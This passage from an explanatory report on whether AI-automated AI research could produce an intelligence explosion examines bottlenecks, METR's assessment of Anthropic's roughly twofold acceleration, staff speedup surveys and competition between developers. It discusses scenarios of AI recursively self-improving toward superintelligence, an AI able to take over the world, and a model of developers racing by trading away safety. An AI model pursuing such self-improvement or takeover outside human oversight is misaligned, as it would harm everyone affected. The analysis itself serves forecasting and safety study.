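For effective compute to grow 1,000-fold in a year with four training runs, each new model would need about 5.6 times as much as the last. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, a 5.6-fold increase takes nine months. Three-month runs would therefore allow AI to progress three times as fast as it has recently, provided the researchers found improvements quickly enough.

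Companies can also improve a model through post-training enhancements, without training a new one from scratch. Forethought's report cites an analysis in which a single enhancement often improved performance in a particular area as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times the compute. An AI company could repeatedly enhance the same model, using each new version to work on the next improvement. But the model's original training may limit how much these enhancements can improve it.

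More efficient training offers another way to save time. Suppose researchers find methods that are four times as efficient. On the same chips, the company can then choose between:

- a three-month run with four times the effective compute
- a six-week run with twice the effective compute
- a run of about three weeks that only matches the previous model

If it found another fourfold gain before every run and always chose the middle option, its runs would last 3 months, 1½ months, ¾ of a month and so on. Together they would take less than six months, however many it completed. But the researchers would have to find each fourfold gain in half the time they needed for the previous one. Real gains have been much smaller so far. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%.

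Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow an intelligence explosion. Model release dates don't provide it, because a company can have several runs under way at once and release the resulting models only weeks apart.

### Data

People add new text to the internet far more slowly than companies expand their training runs. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Experts can make training examples too, but they may struggle to demonstrate how to do something better than any person can.

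AI systems can make some of the missing data themselves. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an example in Epoch AI's essay, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute used to train the original. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, which helps a company run more AI researchers, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best teacher.

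To surpass its teacher, a model needs feedback on its own attempts, which is fairly easy to get in AI research. The essay suggests that better practice tasks might be enough for a software intelligence explosion. AI could write these tasks, but it would also have to make sure that success at them carried over to real research.

Slow feedback in fields such as biology need not slow AI-driven AI research, because writing a better training algorithm doesn't require curing a disease. It could still delay the end of takeoff, since AI research might become 100 times as fast while the supply of new biological data barely grew.

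The length of the delay would depend on how much of a skill transfers between fields. A model that excels at designing experiments on software might need far fewer laboratory results than current models would to become an excellent biologist. Chan and colleagues think the key open question about data is how far learning from checkable feedback extends.

### Tasks only people can do

Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project instantly, and people take as long as ever over the rest. A project that used to take 100 days now takes ten, so research speeds up tenfold. Even infinitely fast AI could not improve on that. The general rule is

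maximum speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)

Automating half of the work can at most double the pace of research, while automating 99% can make it at most 100 times faster. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the limit, so the last few tasks matter more than all the earlier ones.

This rule assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of human work. In reality, extra AI work can sometimes make up for a lack of it. If choosing the most promising experiment takes human judgement, for instance, AI could run all 50 candidates and make the choice less important. Tadepalli allows for this in his ceiling on research effort:

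maximum research effort = (1 − share automated)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ applies to different research tasks rather than to labour and compute. At σ = 0 the ceiling is the same as in the simple rule.

| Share automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 130,000 times |

With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating 90% of tasks raises the limit to about 370-fold. Unlimited AI work on the automated tasks would increase research effort about 37-fold even if nobody changed jobs. Moving people from those tasks to the remaining tenth would put ten times as many people on it, which would multiply the total by ten.

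A company would need an enormous amount of AI labour to come close to this ceiling. In the same model, 100 times as much AI labour as human labour gives about 68 times the original research effort, and 1,000 times as much gives about 207 times. Multiplying research effort also doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. If extra effort helped as little as extra copies do in Davidson and Houlden's central case, 370 times the effort would make progress only about six times as fast.

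The ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks. When the human-only share falls from 10% to 1%, the ceiling at σ = 0.61 rises from about 370-fold to 130,000-fold. If the share shrinks quickly enough, the human tasks never stop the acceleration, even though some always remain. Tadepalli's capability condition therefore concerns the rate of automation and does not require AI to do everything. Chan and colleagues report a similar result from a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and others, in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research can in principle cause explosive growth despite the tasks that are hard to automate.

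Neither model can predict which tasks those will be. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to write down as a task. People would keep the essential but hard-to-specify work in between. He points to software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code, yet products reach users only moderately faster. The simple rule shows how that can happen, because if writing code took up 30% of an engineer's time, doing it instantly would raise output by at most 43%.

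His example is good evidence that automating a task is different from automating a job. It is weaker evidence that people will always have to do the work between tasks, since AI systems may learn to do that too. As long as they can't, the speed of AI research depends on how much of this work each project involves.

### Weak links in the economy

Growth economists make a similar argument about the whole economy. They call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example that computers calculate very quickly, but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. He argues that economic growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late.

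Jones and Tonetti (2026) examine the history of American industries in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They find that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. It accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. Yet decades of automation never caused explosive growth, because the tasks that had not been automated held growth back.

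Their forecasts for AI are correspondingly cautious. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a projection from their paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, which would double the economy in less than six years. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, objects that Jones isn't willing to imagine automation happening early enough, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, which would double the economy about every two and a half years.

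These forecasts are about economic output, which could lag far behind AI's abilities. An economy has to build houses, move goods and care for the sick, while AI research is done almost entirely on computers, so it has fewer physical weak links. A software intelligence explosion could happen inside a few companies while output grew at the modest rates Jones and Tonetti expect. Their work supports the general point that rapid progress on most tasks can have little effect on the total, but it doesn't show how many weak links AI research has.

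### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is already improving AI but doubts that this leads to a fast takeoff. He argues that for an explosion, models must be able to keep improving themselves, each improvement must lead to a bigger one, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues. He expects friction to break all three assumptions. He thinks that as companies use more compute and more AI agents, more of the work gets lost or repeated, so in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

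Much of this friction comes from tasks that AI cannot yet do well. Lambert expects agents to be good at improving a single score, such as how accurately a model predicts text. The best researchers have a different skill, getting many ideas to work together without making the model worse at something else. He says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. If so, an AI that can do only the easy part has automated much less of the job than you would guess from its scores.

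The models' poor results on research tasks in Epoch AI's November tests support him on this point. But AI may learn to balance many goals at once, which would shrink the share of work that only humans can do and raise the ceiling on research effort.

Lambert's argument also involves data. A model with a better score may be no more useful to its users, and there is no simple automatic test of usefulness. An AI company can partly avoid this problem by measuring how much a new model helps with its own research, which takes longer than calculating a score but far less time than a clinical trial.

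Repeated work, one source of friction he describes, is the penalty for doing research in parallel. Another is the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, which is a form of diminishing returns. Neither is a bottleneck of the kinds described above. The models of the loop already include both, and progress still accelerates in some of them.

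The linear progress Lambert expects also requires friction to take a larger share of the gain in each round of research. If each round would double AI's efficiency without friction, and friction always removed 30% of the gain, each round would still multiply efficiency by 1.7. That growth is slower but still exponential. Lambert gives reasons why friction's share might grow, but no measurements of how fast it does.

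By September, he was writing that OpenAI and Anthropic had thousands of agents working fairly productively at once. He still called his position "a moderate's view" in *Where I stand on RSI*, and thought the culture in and around these companies amplified concerns about AI.

### Is the loop too weak?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of other technologies, and considers it already superintelligent in some narrow areas. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains in AI's scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace.

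Because the need for resources grows, the amount of compute available for experiments matters. If experiments have to grow with frontier models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, a company with a fixed number of chips could not keep up the pace, however much AI labour it had. That would make Naam's case very strong. If labour can replace compute as easily as in their first calculation, AI researchers could replace many of the extra chips.

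His point about real research concerns the tasks that still need people, and here the shortfall could shrink quickly. By the simple rule, increasing the automated share of research work from 50% to 95% would raise the maximum speedup from twofold to 20-fold, even without a new way around the other bottlenecks. An accurate measurement of the loop today can therefore still underestimate its later strength.

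Training time and data matter less to his estimate because it measures how strong the loop is now, when companies can still buy more chips and data every year. Both would matter more if the loop became strong enough to accelerate with little outside help.

Naam asks for better data and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In September he saw no signs of acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that two months later METR, which found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, estimated with substantial uncertainty that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. A doubling of the pace would count against Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating, but it would not refute his main claim, because AI can make research much faster without making the acceleration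 self-sustaining.

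## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast is the best public evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own development. The research speedup, meaning how many times faster research staff get work done with AI than without it, can be much larger than the speedup in progress, because faster researchers still depend on a limited number of chips and run out of easy ideas.

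### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Some of the scores were for models Anthropic had never released. METR neither requested nor received access to these models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

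METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Unreleased models were dated by the day most employees could start using them. METR then compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
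| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would otherwise have made in nearly two. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't rule out a much smaller speedup.

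METR sees two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Most of the METR team settled on a doubling. They relied partly on evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said such details could help other developers go faster. METR said readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

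The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right. METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to other work, and Epoch AI's tests of its employees' tasks suggest the gains may not extend very far. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in for this work while preparing to sell shares to the public. The sale had not begun by November 17, the date of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company in this position has reason to appear to investors to be progressing fast and to regulators to be safe, so it is hard to say which way its choices about evidence would bias the result.

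METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the effects of the different causes add together, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

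A better kind of model may have contributed to the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Researchers could have developed such models without much help from AI. Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

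Experiment compute is a further candidate, since METR ruled out only faster growth in the compute used for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would have a strong incentive to give them more chips in proportion. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

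Software progress becomes four times as fast if labour and compute both grow fourfold, but only 2.1 times as fast if labour alone does. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

The source of the extra progress matters a great deal for the length of takeoff. A software intelligence explosion has to work with a fixed number of chips, so the part of the acceleration that came from adding chips would stop. This is true even if Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, in which case AI could be said to have caused the whole increase.

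### From doubled progress to a tenfold research speedup

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's researchers have become about ten times faster. Each step in the estimate depends on an assumption.

| What speeds up | Assumption | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's estimate is right, and AI is the main cause | about 2 times |
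| Software progress | Training compute keeps growing at its old rate | 2–3 times |
| Research labour, at the start | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour speeds up | 4–9 times |
| Research labour, today | Ideas have become harder to find, while human staff grows at its old rate | about 10 times |

The second row follows from the definition of effective compute. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the increase:

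required speedup of software progress = 2 + (progress from training compute ÷ progress from software)

Both terms in the brackets are rates from before the acceleration. If the two rates were equal, software progress must now be three times as fast as it was then. If software contributed twice as much as compute, software progress only needs to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

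For the third row, Cotra assumes that software progress depends on the square root of research labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. To make progress two to three times as fast with the same experiment compute, a company therefore needs four to nine times as much research labour.

The last adjustment allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so after several months at double speed, each further improvement takes more work. Hiring used to make up for this, but the number of human researchers still grows at roughly its old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra puts today's requirement at about ten, but says substantially more or less is plausible.

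A tenfold research speedup in this sense means that each researcher gets through ten days of work in one day, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. Matching that would take far more than ten times as many researchers, about 46 times as many with Davidson and Houlden's central values. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speedup no matter how many people it hired.

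The third step is the weakest. With the exponent of 0.55 from Greenblatt's model, labour would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5–7.4, rather than 4–9. If experiment compute grew as much as labour, as Tadepalli suspects, labour would have to grow only two- to threefold at the start.

The same uncertainty affects how strongly the doubling counts as evidence against a compute bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that it rules out the strongest bottleneck claims, which hold that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless the number of experiments grows too. He assumes that labour sped up while compute did not. If Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips than its earlier growth would have provided, the doubling is much weaker evidence against such a bottleneck.

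### What staff report

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's result. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement adds only a little support, because Cotra's estimate is so uncertain that it would also have agreed with 6 or 20.

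Earlier reports were much lower. A post quoted in *wunan's Shortform* cites an Anthropic survey in which heavy users of AI reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean of over 3x. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI is as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, which it considers very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before the Mythos announcement, put the speedup for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6x.

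Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The two can differ because people may use AI to do more work of little value, such as making extra charts that nobody needs. Participants estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. Also in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

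METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025, it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which means they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

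If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their true speedup would be about 8 rather than 12. The error may have changed, but it would have to be far larger to account for all of the reported speedup.

The trial is now a poor guide to the effect of AI itself. The developers mostly used tools that suggested or edited code while they watched, and the best models of the time could complete software tasks of about an hour at most. Agents can now work for hours on their own, and one person can supervise several at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* gives newer results from a second trial, which began in August 2025. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both results were statistically compatible with no effect, but they probably understated the benefit, because many developers kept tasks out of the trial that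 they did not want to do without AI.

### More code and more progress

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which produce far more code than before. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, this increase means AI coding tools have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

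An example shows why the result is so much lower than eight. Suppose research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else a researcher does held fixed. Eight times as much code then doubles research output. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. If AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, the true figure is lower.

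Even when the code is good, writing it faster does not speed up research equally unless the rest of the work keeps up. Suppose a team writes code for eight times as many ideas as before but has enough chips to test only twice as many. It then runs only twice as many experiments, and it learns less than twice as much if the extra ideas are worse than those it would have tried anyway. Narayanan describes a similar gap at software companies where AI writes nearly all the code but products reach users only moderately faster.

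OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. In September, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much. In November, OpenAI published more detailed figures in a second report with the same title. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July and lines of code about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing.

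Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have produced a similar speedup. We would expect the same result if a shortage of chips were limiting experiments. But the number of experiments is an imperfect measure, since AI could help researchers design better experiments or run larger ones. Anthropic may also be making better use of its models than OpenAI is.

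AI's ability to do research without help is uneven. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents.

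METR found a similar limit at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Most of the speedup so far therefore comes from people working faster with AI, and they remain a possible bottleneck. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

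### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated the company's research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe, or expect, two years' worth of progress in one year. In that case, automation must also have plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

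Anthropic came close to the threshold months before it said so. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that describing the speedup as "roughly two" would have told readers more.

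In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

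Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. There is also a practical reason to act on expectations, because a model's test scores reflect research that people and AI did months earlier, and a company that waits for a clear trend learns about an acceleration late. Anthropic has acknowledged that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. Outsiders can't check the new decision, since Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

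### Will the gains compound?

If AI has already made researchers ten times as fast, better AI should make them faster still, and they should then produce the next improvement sooner. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that no new obstacles will slow progress.

Davidson and Houlden thought that six years of progress at the recent pace could take AI from expert-level researchers to something like superintelligence. As a simple example, the table shows how long that much progress would take in four cases, all starting from a pace that has just doubled.

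| What happens to the pace | Time needed |
|---|---|
| It falls back to the old pace | 6 years |
| It stays doubled | 3 years |
| It doubles again after every two years' worth of progress | 21 months |
| It doubles again after every year's worth of progress | about 12 months |

Only the last case resembles Cotra's extrapolation. A single measured doubling is consistent with all four cases, because we can't infer from it whether or when another will follow.

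There was a reasonable case for the first row. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic found that its best models had been gaining 13.6 points a year on its index. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, returned to the earlier trend. Mowshowitz agrees that, looking only at public models, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its previous speed. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look more unusual than it was.

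Evidence from newer internal models makes a one-time jump less likely. After a single jump, the estimated speedup should have shrunk as later models followed the old trend, but Mowshowitz reports that it rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The public cannot examine most of these models, and even a lasting change of pace would support only the second row of the table. Staff reports of a speedup that grew from 4 to 12 within months are weak evidence of continuing acceleration, if people still overestimate by about as much as they did before.

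METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks, so this finding is also hard to check.

The report surprised people who had studied the question closely. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Davidson considers it strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the loop into three links and has changed his mind about each by a different amount:

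- Better models have added much more research labour than he expected.
- Extra labour has added more to total research effort than he expected, but a shortage of compute could still limit it later.
- Extra research effort has improved models slightly more than he expected.

If factors other than AI caused most of the acceleration, Davidson's reasoning shifts towards the third link. Progress would have sped up mainly because improvements became easier to find, as they did when reinforcement learning started to work well. That would also raise the returns to research effort, on which an explosion depends. Davidson still thinks an explosion may or may not follow. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

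## Does competition make capability gains faster or smoother?

Several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are racing to automate AI research (Booth, 2026, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*). In *Import AI 458* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that actors in many countries are developing AI "at breakneck speed", and that commercial and geopolitical rivalry drowns out concern about what AI could mean for humanity.

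People use competition between AI developers to argue for both slow and fast takeoff. Christiano thinks it keeps each improvement small, because somebody will already have found and used the easier ones. Others think it makes improvements come sooner, because a developer that waits falls behind. Both could be right, since AI could advance in many small steps in very quick succession.

### Why competition might keep steps small

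Christiano argues that very capable AI would be worth a fortune, so many groups will spend heavily on it, and each will look for every useful improvement. By the time anyone can build an incredibly powerful system, somebody should already have built a slightly worse one. The common-sense version in Astral Codex Ten is that if you can build something impressive now, you could probably have built a less impressive version a little earlier, and that would still have been quite impressive.

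Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise $5 billion to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to collect the profits in the meantime. A company that waited for the better system would leave those profits to a rival.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. An AI that would need two years to reach superintelligence on its own should come before one that could do it in two hours. His natural guess is that this time halves each year, so the two-hour AI would arrive about 13 years after the two-year one, long after somebody had started and finished the slower process. Yudkowsky agrees that the slower AI would come first, but he expects a threshold at which a small improvement takes AI from hardly improving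 itself to improving itself very fast. In that case, the two-hour AI could arrive before the two-year AI had finished.

Carl Shulman, who took part in the same debate, adds a statistical argument. When thousands of people contribute ideas, the lucky and unlucky years largely cancel out. If N equally important discoveries arrive at random in an average year, then

typical variation from year to year = 1 ÷ √N

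Progress typically varies by 50% with four discoveries a year, but by only 5% with 400. Shulman therefore thinks it would take a separate, unlikely coincidence for a giant leap in algorithms to happen just as AI starts to speed up its own research.

The calculation assumes that no discovery is worth hundreds of ordinary ones. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger points out that even in a perfectly efficient market, people can be surprised by facts that nobody has discovered yet. Competition makes people search harder, but if one of the remaining discoveries is enormous, whoever finds it will still make an enormous leap.

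### Do researchers miss large gains?

Yudkowsky thinks research communities can overlook valuable opportunities for years. His example in 2021 was machine translation. He guessed that about 300 programmers worldwide worked on it, and that most were applying existing methods to new languages or making tiny changes to beat a record by 1.2%. Much better translation would have been very valuable, but he thought the field was too unexciting to attract people with new ideas.

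He and Christiano also disagreed about Go. Before DeepMind took up the game, Go programs had improved by about 200 Elo points a year. By DeepMind's ratings, the strongest version of its program was about 3,200 points better than the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the earlier rate in about five years. After some adjustments, Christiano's best guess was that DeepMind had put Go about ten years ahead of schedule. He attributed this to a lack of earlier competition, because individual programmers had set the previous records before a large, well-funded team took over. He expects such jumps to be much rarer in fields where everyone is already spending as much as they can.

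In late 2021, Yudkowsky offered a newer example, a program called EfficientZero. It had learned simple Atari video games from about two hours of play, perhaps a quarter of what an earlier DeepMind method would have needed. One of its techniques seemed so obvious to another participant, Beth Barnes, that she wondered why DeepMind had not already tried it. Christiano replied that few people had been working on the problem, and that two- to fourfold gains in a year were normal for that problem. He said he would have been really surprised if the program had turned out to be crucial for robotics, where much larger teams were competing.

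He said his view depended on transformative AI coming from a mainstream line of research, with more work behind it than language models had in 2021. That condition has held so far, because the systems closest to early general AI are language models, the most heavily funded kind of AI. Someone like Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, would say it is too early to judge.

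A competitive field can still produce large jumps in capability. In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which solved about 12% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam for American school pupils. Four months later, the company reported that its first reasoning model, o1, solved 74%. Many well-funded rivals had strong incentives to find this improvement earlier.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI did win gold that year, which favors Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but it didn't give either OpenAI or Google DeepMind a lead, because both reached gold at the same contest.

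Christiano has proposed testing slow against fast takeoff by how much AI earns before it causes explosive growth. He expects tens of trillions of dollars a year. On the fast view, he says, the figure could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion. If each of the six factors of ten in that range is equally likely, the fast view loses a sixth of its original probability every time revenue grows tenfold without a takeoff. At $100 billion it has lost two-thirds, so the odds of slow takeoff over fast are three times what they were at the start. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level in July 2026.

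Byrnes rejects the calculation because he thinks language models are not an early form of the AI that will become superintelligent. In his view, a belief in fast takeoff therefore implies nothing about how much language models will earn. Christiano answers that if language models transform the world first, takeoff will have been slow in the sense that matters. The revenue is good evidence that competing companies find profitable uses for weaker AI. It is also evidence against the expectation, which Yudkowsky largely held, that regulation would keep AI from earning much before superintelligence. But it can't rule out a sudden advance by a different kind of AI.

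### Why competitors fill gaps quickly

The argument that competition speeds up AI depends on what a developer loses by waiting. Suppose teaching a model a new skill costs $1 billion today but only $500 million in a year, and the skill would earn $400 million a year. A developer without rivals would wait, because it would save $500 million and lose only $400 million. If a rival would use that year to win customers worth another $300 million, waiting would cost $700 million, so the developer would teach the skill now.

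The developer of an early general AI would therefore soon fix any weakness that it knew how to fix and could profit from fixing. This is consistent with companies' recent purchases of huge numbers of practice tasks for skills that customers want. For the same reason, the first general AI will probably already be far better than people at some things, as AI is becoming in mathematics. The abilities it still lacks will tend to be those that are hard to train or that hardly anyone would pay for.

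Competition can also weaken the incentive to invent. If rivals can copy the new skill within three months, the developer earns only about $100 million before it has to share the market, so it may prefer to let somebody else pay for the research. This problem is worst for expensive, uncertain work such as redesigning how AI learns, and mildest for skills that companies already know how to train. The ability to do AI research is a special case because it benefits its developer even if no customer uses it.

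Rivals also divide the available chips and researchers and repeat one another's experiments. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, four equal companies that shared nothing would each advance at a quarter of the speed of a single company with all their resources. Competition speeds up the leader only if extra investment or learning from rivals makes up for this loss. It probably does speed up the leader, because investment in AI has grown so much, but nobody can observe how much a single developer would have invested without rivals.

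### A model of racing

Developers can also go faster by taking less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this as a game between several teams that are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so

team's score = ability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. The probability that its AI is safe equals the safety level the team chose, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

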